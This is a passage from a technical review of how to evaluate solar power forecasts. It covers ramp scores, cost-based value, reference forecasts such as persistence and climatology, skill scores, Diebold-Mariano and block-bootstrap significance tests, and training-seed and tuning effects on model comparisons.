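Ramp scores depend on how strictly a correct forecast is defined. Nie and colleagues count a ramp whenever the clear-sky index changes by more than 0.1 between two consecutive five-minute values. A forecast gets credit only if its index also changes by more than 0.1 in the same five-minute step and direction, and the size of the change is within 30% of the true one. Suppose irradiance falls from 800 to 400 W/m² at 12:30. A model gets no credit for forecasting exactly this drop for 12:35, or a drop of 550 W/m² for 12:30, although a battery operator would find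 both forecasts useful.

The rule also conflicts with how the networks were trained. If a model can predict the cloud's arrival only to within half an hour, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error spreads the drop over six steps. With a clear-sky irradiance of 800 W/m², the index then falls by 0.08 per step, which is below the threshold, so the forecast contains no ramp. Nie and colleagues suggest that the training target is part of the explanation.

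Persistence doesn't do much better. It mostly catches less than 10% of ramps, by repeating the fluctuations of an hour ago, which is about what chance would give. Ramps make up 10% to 24% of the test samples, so a forecast with ramps at random times would still match the direction of 5% to 12% of them, and the size of fewer.

Some of the ramp scores are also based on very few events. The published percentages for Hong Kong imply about 42 ramps at 60 minutes ahead and 26 at 90 minutes. Persistence caught 2.4% of ramps at 60 minutes, 19.2% at 90 minutes and 3.1% at 120 minutes, a variation that looks like noise.

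The strict criterion very probably contributes to the low scores, but how much is unknown, because Nie and colleagues publish results only for the 30% tolerance. Their example forecasts clearly show that models trained on squared error smooth out ramps, and this finding doesn't depend on the tolerance. Rescoring the same forecasts with timing windows of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would distinguish models that predict a ramp slightly early or late from models that miss it altogether.

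A ramp score also has to count false alarms, which SolarBench's does not. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, and the critical success index, which divides the hits by all events that were forecast or observed. If 100 ramps occur and a model forecasts 60, 30 of them correctly, it catches 30% of the ramps, but the 30 false alarms lower its critical success index to 30 / (100 + 30), or 23%.

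### What a forecast is worth

Forecasts are meant to improve decisions, so the most direct measure is money. Suppose the farm's owner has to sell the noon hour in advance, and pays £40 for each megawatt-hour of shortfall and loses £10 for each megawatt-hour of surplus. With the two-outcome weather, selling 8 MWh costs £96 on average, selling the mean of 5.6 MWh costs £72, and selling 2 MWh costs £36. The 2 MWh offer is the best of the three, even though it has the worst MAE and RMSE as a forecast.

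This cost is 50 times the pinball loss for the 20th percentile, because 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2. More generally, Gneiting and colleagues point out that if a user takes the action with the lowest expected cost under a forecast, averaging the resulting costs is equivalent to averaging a proper score. Each user's costs therefore correspond to some proper score, though seldom to the RMSE.

HEFTCom2024 is the best test of how forecast accuracy relates to revenue in practice. The teams forecast the output of a 3.6 GW portfolio and sold it in a simulated British day-ahead market with real prices. Browell and colleagues found that the teams' rankings by accuracy and by revenue were highly correlated, and one team won both. Among the more accurate teams, each 1 MWh reduction in pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000).

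But the forecasting and trading rankings differed, and two teams reached the top ten in trading but not in forecasting. Three teams earned over £500,000 more than they would have by offering their median forecast, because they also predicted whether a surplus or a shortfall would be cheaper. Browell and colleagues equate this gain with a forecast improvement of more than 10%. Offering a perfect forecast unchanged would have earned only £3.2 million more than the winner's total of about £89 million, while perfect trading decisions would have earned £105 million.

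The team Rnt came second in trading although it mostly offered its median forecast, a result that no error measure would show. It used its own AI weather model, so its errors were less similar to everyone else's, and an error costs less when the rest of the market has not made it too. The portfolio included a 1.2 GW wind farm, so these results apply only partly to PV.

### One score, a few, or the user's own?

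There are three main positions on which measures a benchmark should use. In *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, a paper with more than 30 authors, Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues (2020) recommend one common score, an RMSE-based skill score against a standard reference forecast. They argue that, with appropriate caveats, it allows comparison across places and periods. Nguyen and Müsgens also ask every paper to report at least an RMSE-based skill score, so that its results can be compared with most earlier studies. The great advantage of a single score is that authors can't search for the measure on which their model wins. But optimising the RMSE alone produces smooth forecasts. Yang and colleagues know this, and also recommend studying the joint distribution of forecasts and observations.

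Möhrlen and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that no measure is universally best and that users should derive the measure from what errors cost them, or combine several measures weighted by importance. This is right for a company choosing a supplier, but it works less well for a public benchmark, because costs differ between users, change from hour to hour and are often confidential. A ranking by revenue in the British market of spring 2024 would be of little use to a battery operator in Spain.

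A small fixed set of measures is the best compromise, provided that the organisers name in advance the one that decides the ranking. Otherwise the old problem returns, because with five measures most entrants can come first on at least one. The organisers should also apply each measure to the quantity for which it is consistent. Participants could submit the mean and a fixed list of percentiles for every time step. The RMSE of the mean would then rank point forecasts, and the average pinball loss or the CRPS would rank probabilistic ones. The MAE would apply to the 50th percentile. Bias, coverage and a ramp table would appear next to the ranking without affecting it.

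If the organisers publish every submitted forecast, as HEFTCom2024 did, users can rank the forecasts afterwards by their own costs. For example, a trader who pays four times as much for a shortfall as for a surplus can rank them by their loss at the 20th percentile. Users don't have to write the scoring code themselves, because the forecasting group of IEA Wind offers a free R package, evalprob4cast, for scoring probabilistic and event forecasts.

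### Averaging over plants and lead times

Even with one measure, the organisers must decide how to average it across plants. Suppose model A has an MAE of 1 MW at a 10 MW plant and 5 MW at a 100 MW plant, while model B has 0.6 MW at the first and 6 MW at the second. If each plant counts equally, B ranks first, with an average error of 6% of capacity against 7.5% for A. If the errors are added in megawatts, A ranks first, with a total of 6 MW against 6.6 MW for B.

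Counting plants equally suits a benchmark meant to measure how well a method works at a typical plant. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* does this for its 18 series, so that neither large plants nor regions with more complete records get extra weight. Sun and colleagues pool all forecasts from their two systems, which makes little difference there because the systems are side by side and about the same size. When plants cluster, for example if 80 of 100 are in one province, equal weighting lets that province's weather decide the ranking, so it is better to average within each region first and then across regions.

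The order of the steps also matters for the RMSE, as it did for the one-day tests. Two plants with RMSEs of 5% and 15% of capacity average 10%, but pooling their squared errors gives 11.2%. Researchers face a similar choice when they train the same network several times from different random starting points. Sun and colleagues average the errors of their three runs. Averaging the three forecasts first would create a small ensemble, which usually has a lower error than the single model the paper describes.

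Pooling squared errors across lead times gives the longest ones the most weight. The ViT network's median RMSE on SolarBench is about one and a half times as large at two hours as at ten minutes, so each two-hour forecast contributes about 2.4 times as much to a pooled squared error as a ten-minute one. Improving the shortest forecasts would barely change the pooled error. If the organisers want one figure for a whole task, they should compute each lead time's error separately, divide it by the error of a common reference at that lead time, and average the ratios with weights published in advance.

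## Which simple forecasts should every model have to beat?

A forecast can have a small error simply because the weather was easy to predict. Suppose the clear-sky index averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05 at a desert solar farm, and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 at a farm in a cloudy region. One model forecasts the desert farm's index with an RMSE of 0.06, and another forecasts the cloudy farm's index with an RMSE of 0.15. The desert model has the smaller error, but it does worse than forecasting 0.95 for every hour, which would give an RMSE of 0.05. The other model does much better than forecasting 0.5 for every hour, which would give an RMSE of 0.25.

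Weather forecasters therefore distinguish accuracy from skill. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines skill as the accuracy of a forecast relative to a reference forecast, usually an unskilled one. The skill score expresses this as a number:

skill score = 1 − (RMSE of the model / RMSE of the reference)

The desert model has a skill score of −20% against the constant forecast, and the cloudy model has 40%. A perfect forecast would score 100%.

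Researchers also compute the score from other error measures, which changes its size. If a model's RMSE is 0.8 times that of the reference, its skill is 20%. The same forecasts have a skill of 36% when the formula uses mean squared error, because 0.8² is 0.64. A benchmark has to specify the error measure as well as the reference.

### Persistence and climatology, step by step

The usual reference forecasts need only the plant's past output and a clear-sky calculation. For example, the 10 MW farm delivers 3.4 MW at noon and could deliver 6.8 MW under a clear sky, so its clear-sky index is 0.5. The forecast is for a late-afternoon hour in which a clear sky would give 2.55 MW. Suppose the index averages 0.7 over the farm's history, and the farm delivered 2.3 MW in the same hour yesterday.

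| Reference | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Plain persistence | Output now | 3.4 MW |
| Previous-day persistence | Output in the same hour yesterday | 2.3 MW |
| Smart persistence | Index now × clear-sky power in the target hour, 0.5 × 2.55 | 1.3 MW |
| Climatology | Average index × clear-sky power in the target hour, 0.7 × 2.55 | 1.8 MW |

Plain persistence assumes that output will stay at its current level, so it can forecast more than the farm could deliver under a cloudless sky. For this reason Habte, Gueymard and colleagues (2024), in *Principles and Practical Methods for Estimating Uncertainty and Evaluating Solar Irradiance Data*, advise against it except at lead times that are multiples of 24 hours, when the sun is back in almost the same place.

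Previous-day persistence often needs data that don't exist yet when the forecast is due. With a 10:00 deadline, for example, today's output at 15:00 can't serve as the forecast for 15:00 tomorrow because nobody knows it yet. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem in their day-ahead smart persistence by using the index from 48 hours before the target hour.

The name "smart persistence" has at least two meanings. Some papers use it for the calculation in the table. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) uses it for the average of the last n values of the index, which is the same as the calculation in the table when n = 1 and approaches climatology when n is very large. The best n grows with the lead time, and beyond a certain lead time climatology is better than any average over a limited number of values.

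Definitions of climatology vary even more. Khan and colleagues average the output for each month and hour, while Nguyen and Müsgens describe a constant equal to the average of the whole sample. For the 10 MW farm, a constant equal to mean daylight output would be 3.0 MW, which the farm also could not produce in the late-afternoon hour.

A model's skill against climatology can depend heavily on whether the climatology averages raw irradiance or the clear-sky index. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* tests simple references on irradiance at Ajaccio, Corsica, and gives climatology an nRMSE of about 71% of mean irradiance at every lead time. A mix of persistence and climatology had an nRMSE of 35% at ten hours ahead, where persistence should contribute almost nothing. A climatology of the clear-sky index should therefore also have had an error of about 35%, so the published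 one was probably an average of raw irradiance. A model with an nRMSE of 35% would have about 50% skill against the raw-irradiance climatology and none against the clear-sky-index one.

### The best mix of persistence and climatology

Smart persistence is hard to beat a few minutes ahead, and climatology is better when the present sky is a poor guide to the target hour. A weighted average of the two covers both cases. Murphy discussed this combination for weather forecasts in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992). Dazhi Yang derived its relation to the two simpler references for solar forecasting in *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019).

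Let k be the clear-sky index now and K the index in the target hour. Assume that the index is stationary, meaning that its mean m, its variance V and the correlation g between k and K do not change over time. The mean squared errors are then:

- Smart persistence forecasts k. Its error is K − k, and the mean square is V + V − 2gV = 2V(1 − g).
- Climatology forecasts m. Its error is K − m, and the mean square is V.
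- The mix forecasts w × k + (1 − w) × m. Its error is (K − m) − w × (k − m), and the mean square is V(1 − 2wg + w²).

The last expression is smallest when w = g, so the best weight for persistence is the correlation at that lead time. The error of the best mix is V(1 − g²). The table gives the three RMSEs in units of the index's standard deviation.

| Correlation g | Smart persistence | Climatology | Best mix |
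|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Persistence beats climatology only when g is above 0.5. The mix has its largest advantage at 0.5, where its RMSE is 13% lower than that of either persistence or climatology. At that value of g, a model with an RMSE of 0.8 standard deviations has 20% skill against persistence or climatology, but only about 8% against the mix.

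The choice of reference forecast matters even more at long lead times. If g, the autocorrelation of the clear-sky index, is zero, a forecaster who submits the average index every day has 29% skill against smart persistence without predicting any day-to-day variation. Most of the day-ahead skill that papers report against persistence may come from this effect.

This mix is the standard reference in the RMSE-based skill score that Yang and colleagues recommend for single-valued solar forecasts.

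### How the mix does on real data

Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, tested the recommendation at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda of south-eastern South America. For hourly forecasts, the mix had by far the lowest RMSE of the simple references at every lead time and was almost as accurate as a regression fitted to the last five values of the index. At ten-minute resolution, persistence averaged over several values was about as good for the first hour.

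The ranking depends on the error measure. For the MAE, the simplest form of smart persistence was competitive up to about three hours ahead, and climatology was a poor choice throughout. The ranking also changed at Ajaccio, where the mix had a lower nRMSE than persistence one hour ahead (21.3% against 22.1%) but a higher nMAE (13.9% against 11.9%). This is expected, because the weight g minimises only squared errors. A skill score based on the MAE therefore needs a reference fitted to absolute errors.

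The Ajaccio results also show how little a model may improve on a good reference. A neural network in an earlier study of the same data had an nRMSE of just under 20% one hour ahead, which is a skill of about 10% against persistence and 6% against the mix.

*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* proposes two more references, a variant of the mix that also uses an older measurement and the plain average of several simple methods. The average did best overall at Ajaccio, with an nRMSE of 20.5% one hour ahead, but it was worse than the mix for forecasts three or more hours ahead. The paper advises researchers to try all the simple methods and either use the best one or justify their choice. That is reasonable for a single study, but a shared benchmark needs the same reference for everyone, and the gains over the mix are too small to justify a more complicated reference.

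### Objections to the mix

Errors in the clear-sky model carry over to every reference forecast that uses the clear-sky index. Suppose the model is right at noon but gives 2.55 MW for a late-afternoon hour when the farm's tilted panels actually produce 3.0 MW. A smart persistence forecast made at noon would then be 0.45 MW too low even on a cloudless day, the easiest case to forecast. A poor clear-sky model therefore weakens the reference and raises every skill score measured against it.

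Even a good clear-sky model has to be applied consistently. In *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence*, persistence had a lower error in all three test periods when the researchers used the same site-specific clear-sky curve to compute the index and to convert it back into power. Benchmark organisers should publish the clear-sky power for every plant and time step, and compute the reference forecasts themselves.

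**Real skies are not stationary.** If they were, the RMSE of persistence would be at most 1.41 times that of the mix, unless the correlation were negative. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* used 15-minute data for irradiance on a tilted surface on the Greek island of Tilos. At 150 minutes ahead, persistence had an nRMSE of 117%, 4.5 times the mix's 26%. The cause may be the hours near sunrise and sunset, when dividing by a tiny clear-sky value produces an erratic index. A model with an nRMSE of 30% would have 74% skill against this persistence forecast and −15% against the mix.

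The mix of persistence and climatology can also do worse than persistence alone, although in theory it never should. At 15 minutes ahead on Tilos, its nRMSE was 19.3%, against 13.5% for persistence. It is safer to choose, for each lead time, the weight that gives the lowest squared error in megawatts on the training data. A weight of 1 reproduces persistence and a weight of 0 reproduces climatology, so the fitted mix can't be worse than either on those data. The organisers should also limit the index to a fixed range, as SolarBench does.

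The weights in the mix depend on an average and a correlation, which a researcher might mistakenly compute from the test period. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues fitted the references once on 2019 and once on 2020, the test year, and the results differed only slightly. A reference tuned on the test year is also a little harder to beat, so the mistake makes the researcher's own forecast look slightly worse by comparison. Using only the training period easily avoids the problem. A new plant has no training period, so the organisers would have to use the average and correlation from nearby plants.

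A skill score removes much of the difference between sites but not all of it, as the meta-analysis of skill scores found for snowy and polar climates. Two sites can have the same reference error, one because of slow-moving cloud banks, which a weather model or satellite forecast may predict well, and the other because of small clouds that form and dissolve on the spot, which every method predicts poorly.

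Pooling the sites before computing the score makes the problem worse. The desert farm and the cloudy farm from the start of this section would then share one climatology, an index of 0.725. A forecaster who knows only which farm is in the desert could submit 0.95 for that farm and 0.5 for the other, every hour of the year, and have 37% skill against this reference. Hamill and Juras (2006) describe this problem for several scores that weather services use. The remedy is to compute the reference separately for each plant and let its average vary by season.

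### Persistence error as a measure of difficulty

The error of a reference forecast also indicates how hard a site is to forecast. Nie and colleagues found that the relative RMSE of smart persistence on SolarBench tracked the errors of neural networks closely, with correlations typically above 0.85 across models and lead times. They also tested a variability index, which measures how strongly the clear-sky index fluctuates from one five-minute interval to the next, but its relation to the networks' errors was weak and inconsistent.

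A correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation unexplained, so persistence error can't replace a test at each site. SUNSET, for example, lost to smart persistence in Nottingham, where the persistence error was lowest. There are also few sites, and results for neighbouring lead times at one site are hardly independent.

Cloud type explains some of the differences. Persistence errors were generally low under clear skies and thin cloud, higher under thick cloud and highest under patchy cloud. Nottingham was an exception, where errors were higher under thick cloud than under patchy cloud. At Kologo in Ghana, thick cloud was comparatively easy to forecast ten minutes ahead but among the hardest conditions two hours ahead. A benchmark should therefore publish the persistence error for each plant and lead time next to the model scores. This takes almost no computation and lets readers see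 whether a low error comes from the model or from easy sky conditions.

### References for probabilistic forecasts

A forecast distribution needs a reference that is also a distribution. Doubleday and colleagues found that the references researchers were using varied widely. In *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts* (2020), they compared ten variants from six classes of reference on 2018 data, for forecasts within the hour and at hourly resolution. Their code is public as the package *kdayday/solarbenchmarks*.

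| Class | Where the distribution comes from |
|---|---|
| Climatology | All past values at the site |
| Complete-history persistence ensemble | All past clear-sky indices for the same time of day |
| Persistence ensemble | Only the most recent measurements |
| Weather-model ensemble | Several runs of a weather model |
| Gaussian error distribution | A bell curve around a single-valued forecast |
| Markov-chain mixture | How the index has moved from its present level in the past |

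Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, say that a reference model should be easy to build, use only the site's own history and be well calibrated. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) should be as low as possible, reflect how difficult the site is to forecast and stay nearly the same whichever period the researcher computes it on. The persistence ensemble does not meet these criteria because its score depends on how many past measurements it includes, which each researcher chooses.

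Plain climatology fails because it gives noon and sunrise the same distribution, so any model that follows the sun's daily path appears skilful by comparison. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues solve this by sorting past measurements into bins according to the clear-sky irradiance at the time. For the 10 MW farm, the forecast for a noon with 6.8 MW of clear-sky power would be the distribution of all past outputs in hours with about that much clear-sky power.

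Gneiting and colleagues replace the bins with isotonic distributional regression. It needs no tuning and assumes only that higher clear-sky irradiance never makes high output less likely. It produced the well-calibrated but very wide forecast in the Bondville comparison.

These references don't use current sky conditions, so they are too easy to beat at short lead times. When g is 0.9, smart persistence has an RMSE 55% below that of climatology, so a model could get a high score just by using the latest measurement. The regression of Gneiting and colleagues can take smart persistence as a second input, and this version would be the natural reference for the next few hours. It is not yet an agreed standard, and Gneiting and colleagues call for direct comparisons with the older references.

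### Should a strong baseline be compulsory too?

Beyond about six hours ahead, nearly any method that uses a weather forecast beats a naive reference. Suppose the correlation g is 0.2 for the next day, so the best mix has an RMSE of 0.98 standard deviations. Suppose also that a weather forecast, after a simple correction, has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. By the same formula as before, its RMSE is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A new neural network that uses this weather forecast and reaches an RMSE of 0.58 has 41% skill against the mix. Most of that skill comes from the weather forecast, because the network's RMSE is only 3% lower than that of the simple correction.

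The Bondville results show the same thing with real data. Measured by CRPS, the best neural network had 39% skill against the reference that uses no weather forecast, but only 10% against the older method that looks up past days with similar weather forecasts.

Comparing models with a strong baseline would measure this smaller margin directly. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, are a good candidate. They train quickly, accept weather forecasts and recent output as input columns, and did much better in the study of a Californian PVDAQ plant than Chronos-2 did without further training. For plants with no history to train on, an alternative is a physical model chain, which converts forecast irradiance into power through models of the panels and the inverter. Khan and colleagues list it as a stronger reference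 than persistence or climatology.

Solar Forecast Arbiter sets a precedent for supplying reference forecasts centrally. It creates irradiance forecasts from weather models for all of its reference sites, and power forecasts for its reference power plants. For probabilistic tests, it uses a persistence ensemble for the next hour and an ensemble of weather-model runs for the next day. Users can also upload their own reference forecasts. For example, a team improving a solar version of a weather model could upload forecasts from the earlier version.

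The argument against requiring a strong baseline is that it isn't simple. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* argues that a reference should work everywhere without special knowledge, and that simple methods are preferable to elaborate ones that are only slightly better. Trees have settings to tune and depend on the amount of training data, so a researcher who tunes a new model carefully and the trees hardly at all can easily beat them. Tree software will also improve, and if the baseline changed every year, skill scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

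Because of these problems, the trees should stay out of the skill formula, but the test should still include them. The mix of persistence and climatology should remain the denominator, because its definition can stay fixed for decades. The organisers should train the trees once for each track, with the same information as the entrants and with published code and settings, and list them as an ordinary entry in every results table. If they later add a better baseline, the old one can stay in the table. A paper whose model doesn't beat the trees may still be worth publishing, for example because the model needs no local training data, but readers would be able to see that the trees did at least as well.

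## When is one model really better, and what must be reported?

Suppose a new network's average error at the 10 MW farm over a test year is 0.02 MW lower than that of the boosted trees. The network may be better, the weather that year may have suited it, its training may have started from a lucky set of random numbers, or its developers may have tuned it for a month and the trees for an afternoon. Readers can't tell which from the two published errors alone.

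### Why thousands of hours are far fewer tests

If fog that the weather model missed covers a solar farm at 10:00, both models' power forecasts will probably be wrong at 11:00 and 12:00 too, so the later hours add little evidence about which model is better. Möhrlen and colleagues note that weather is typically correlated over three to four days. Statisticians often ask for at least 30 independent cases, so they recommend 90 to 120 days of continuous data. By the same reckoning, a full year has about 4,380 daylight hours but only about 90 to 120 independent cases.

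Overlapping forecasts inflate the count further. A service that issues a four-hour forecast every 15 minutes predicts each quarter-hour 16 times. *Assessing Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ensembles on 257,824 pairs of forecast and measurement, but all the pairs came from 24 sites and 18 days in July 2026, which is about five independent spells of weather.

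Neighbouring plants also share weather. By the formula for the error of a regional total, a hundred plants with a correlation ρ of 0.3 count as only about three independent ones. For a comparison of two models, ρ is the correlation between plants in the difference between the models' errors. This is often lower than the correlation in either model's errors, because taking the difference cancels much of the difficulty the plants share.

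### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test for such data comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Diebold and Mariano. It has four steps.

1. For each hour t, compute both models' losses, such as their absolute or squared errors, and subtract one from the other. The result is dₜ.
2. Average dₜ over all n hours. Call this average D.
3. Estimate V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, γₖ is the covariance between values k hours apart, and h is the lead time in hours.
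4. Divide D by √(V / n). If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy at the 5% level.

In the example, D is 0.02 MW. Suppose the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. If they were independent, the statistic would be 2.6, and the network would count as significantly better. But if the lead time is four hours, and the correlations between differences one, two and three hours apart are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, V is 2.75 times as large and the statistic falls to 1.6, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

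The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of ideal forecasts h steps ahead are at most (h − 1)-dependent, meaning that errors h or more steps apart are independent. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits this observation to Diebold and Mariano. For example, four-hour forecasts issued at noon and at 13:00 share three hours of weather that neither could foresee, while forecasts issued four hours apart share none. Real solar forecasts are not ideal, and a weather model may predict too much sun all week, so a careful researcher includes more lags than the rule requires. For day-ahead forecasts, it is simpler to average the losses over each day first and test the daily values.

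The test makes few assumptions. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the loss can be almost any measure, including the CRPS of a probabilistic forecast. For short tests, researchers usually add a correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), an economics paper, sets out. It multiplies the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

and compares the result with Student's t distribution, which has a slightly higher threshold. With 30 daily values and a lead time of two days, the factor is 0.95. With a year of daily values it is 0.996, so the correction hardly matters for a benchmark of the recommended length.

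The main assumption is that the differences don't stay correlated for too long. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that as the correlation grows, the test becomes less able to detect a real advantage, and beyond a certain point it also reports differences that don't exist. Simple baselines are the most likely to cause such long-lasting correlation. During a cloudy fortnight, for example, climatology forecasts too much output every day, so its disadvantage against a good model persists. Coroneo and Iacone point out that a good forecast may therefore fail the test against a poor baseline but pass it against a competitor that is nearly as good. Researchers should check the correlation of the differences before they trust a "not significant" result against climatology.

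### The paired block bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The researcher builds an artificial test year by drawing pieces of the real one at random, with replacement, so some pieces appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the gap between the models on the artificial year and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

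Resampling single hours would treat the hours of one foggy morning as independent, so researchers resample blocks of consecutive days. Seven-day blocks are longer than the three to four days over which weather is typically correlated, and a year still contains 52 of them. If the test covers several plants, each block should include data from all of them, so that a front that crossed the whole region counts as one event.

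In a paired comparison, both models are tested on the same blocks, so most of the effect of difficult weather cancels out of the gap between their errors. Möhrlen and colleagues show the benefit with six models at 29 wind farms in northern Germany. When they compared the spread of each model's errors across the farms, only one model was clearly worse than the rest. After they subtracted a reference model's error at each farm, two more were significantly worse.

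### A worked case: eight models against one

*Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting*, the PVDAQ study, is a good example of these methods because the researchers set their criterion before scoring. They combined eight predictors: three neural networks, a climatology adjusted to current output, three methods that look up similar past days, and LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees). They fitted the weights, which varied by lead time, on the second half of 2023. They then tested the ensemble on January to October 2024, at lead times from 15 minutes to four hours, with archived weather forecasts as input.

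To count as a practical improvement, the ensemble's average error had to be at least 0.2 percentage points of capacity lower than that of both the strongest single model, which turned out to be LightGBM, and a fine-tuned version of the foundation model Chronos-2. The 95% interval for each reduction had to lie entirely above zero, and the ensemble had to do no worse at four hours. The intervals come from 2,000 paired resamples of seven-day blocks.

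| Data | Ensemble compared with | Gain in MAE, points of capacity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVDAQ plant | LightGBM | 0.185 | 0.118 to 0.247 |
| PVDAQ plant | Fine-tuned Chronos-2 | 0.277 | 0.067 to 0.505 |
| GEFCom2014 | LightGBM | 0.002 | −0.036 to 0.031 |
| GEFCom2014 | The same eight models, equally weighted | 0.269 | 0.094 to 0.454 |

On the PVDAQ plant, the ensemble's daylight error was 4.315% of capacity, against 4.500% for LightGBM. The gain of 0.185 percentage points is statistically clear but below the 0.2 threshold, and the researchers kept the threshold and reported the miss. The interval for the gain extends to 0.247, so the true gain could still be above 0.2. For a plant with 893 kW of panels, the gain is 1.65 kW, and whether that justifies running eight models depends on what errors cost the owner.

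The ensemble's gain over Chronos-2 is larger than its gain over LightGBM but much less certain. LightGBM makes up between 62% and 74% of the ensemble at the shortest and longest lead times, so the LightGBM and ensemble forecasts mostly rise and fall together, and the difference between them is steady. Chronos-2 makes different errors, and how it compares with the ensemble changes with the season. The ensemble was ahead from January to May and in October, but Chronos-2 was ahead from June to September, so a test covering only those four months would have ranked Chronos-2 first.

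Test length also affects whether a gap is detectable. With 305 test days, the interval around the gain over LightGBM extends about 0.064 points on each side. If the differences vary similarly throughout the year, the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so a 90-day test would give an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.30, and a 30-day test would give one that includes zero.

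On the GEFCom2014 data, the ensemble's advantage over LightGBM disappeared. The one-month test holds only about four seven-day blocks, so even its interval is a rough estimate. The ensemble beat equal weighting on both datasets, which supports learning the weights but doesn't show that the ensemble needs eight models. When the researchers removed one predictor at a time from the PVDAQ ensemble and refitted the rest, removing the adjusted climatology or one of the look-up methods made no difference.

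That experiment involved eight comparisons. When there are no real differences, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which turns 95% intervals into 99.375% intervals. After this correction, only one of the neural networks, N-HiTS, still made a clearly positive contribution. Even LightGBM, whose removal hurt the most, had an interval that included zero. A leaderboard with 20 entries has 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would look significantly different without a correction.

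The study also shows that results for Chronos-2 depend heavily on whether it was fine-tuned. The zero-shot version had a daylight error of 7.7%, which fell to 4.59% after 3,000 training updates on the plant's own records. The fine-tuned version's MAE was 2% higher than LightGBM's, and its RMSE was 11% higher. A paper that tested only the zero-shot version could conclude that foundation models are poor at PV forecasting. If it tested only the fine-tuned version, readers might not learn that the model needed four years of local data.

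These intervals describe one plant, one period and one set of trained models. They leave out the uncertainty about other plants and the randomness of training.

### Luck in training

A neural network starts from random parameters and usually sees its training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so training the same network with another seed gives different forecasts. The Diebold-Mariano test compares fixed sets of forecasts. Researchers widely use it to compare models, although *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that this was not its original purpose. A significant result shows that one set of forecasts was better, but the method that produced it might still do worse after retraining.

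On GEFCom2014, the PVDAQ study trained every model with three seeds. The standard deviation of the error across seeds was 0.008 points for the ensemble and 0.005 for LightGBM, both larger than the 0.002-point gap between the two models. On the PVDAQ plant, the study used only one seed, so the variation between seeds is unknown. If it is as small as on GEFCom2014, retraining probably wouldn't reverse the 0.185-point gap there.

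Seeds can matter far more than this. Sheng and colleagues trained each network in R²Energy five times. For solar forecasts one hour ahead in Anhui, the LSTM averaged an MAE of 0.217 of capacity, with a standard deviation of 0.135. The GRU, a similar network, averaged 0.053, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

A standard deviation that large suggests that the five LSTM runs fell into two groups. If two runs scored 0.053, like the GRU, and three failed runs scored about 0.326, the average would be 0.217 and the standard deviation 0.134. The bidirectional LSTM, which reads the history in both directions, had an average of 0.163 and a standard deviation of 0.134, which fits the same pattern with two failed runs instead of three. The RMSEs of both networks also fit this pattern.

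The LSTM probably matched the GRU when training worked and failed in the same way when it didn't, so its average describes neither outcome. At 72 hours ahead in Anhui, where all five runs seem to have worked, the LSTM's error was 0.0875 and the GRU's was 0.0858.

An operator would see from the validation data that a run had failed and would train the network again, so the relevant figures are the error of the successful runs and the failure rate. Researchers should therefore publish the score of every run as well as the average. The number of runs also matters, because if training fails 40% of the time, a researcher who trains once has a 60% chance of never seeing a failure. With three runs the chance is 22%, and with five it is 8%.

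### Unequal tuning and unequal inputs

A new model can also win because its baseline was poorly tuned. For their plant in Porto, Khan and colleagues tuned eleven models by random search and also ran an automated tool, FLAML, for seven minutes on two processor cores. FLAML chose a random forest of only seven trees, with an nRMSE of 12.00% of capacity, while the random forest they had tuned themselves scored 11.71%. This 0.29-point gap between two random forests is larger than the 0.21 points separating the seven best models in the study.

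Even a careful hyperparameter search can favour one family of models. Sheng and colleagues tried the same learning rates for every network, but they limited the Transformers to internal widths of 32 or 64 and gave the recurrent networks 128 or 256. They conclude that simple recurrent networks are more reliable than complex architectures, which may be true, but wider Transformers might have done better.

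A baseline can also get less data than the new model. In a first comparison on GEFCom2014, Sun and colleagues' ensemble had a 6.2% lower error than gradient boosting. But the boosting model had not received past weather as input or trained on the later months used to fit the ensemble's weights.

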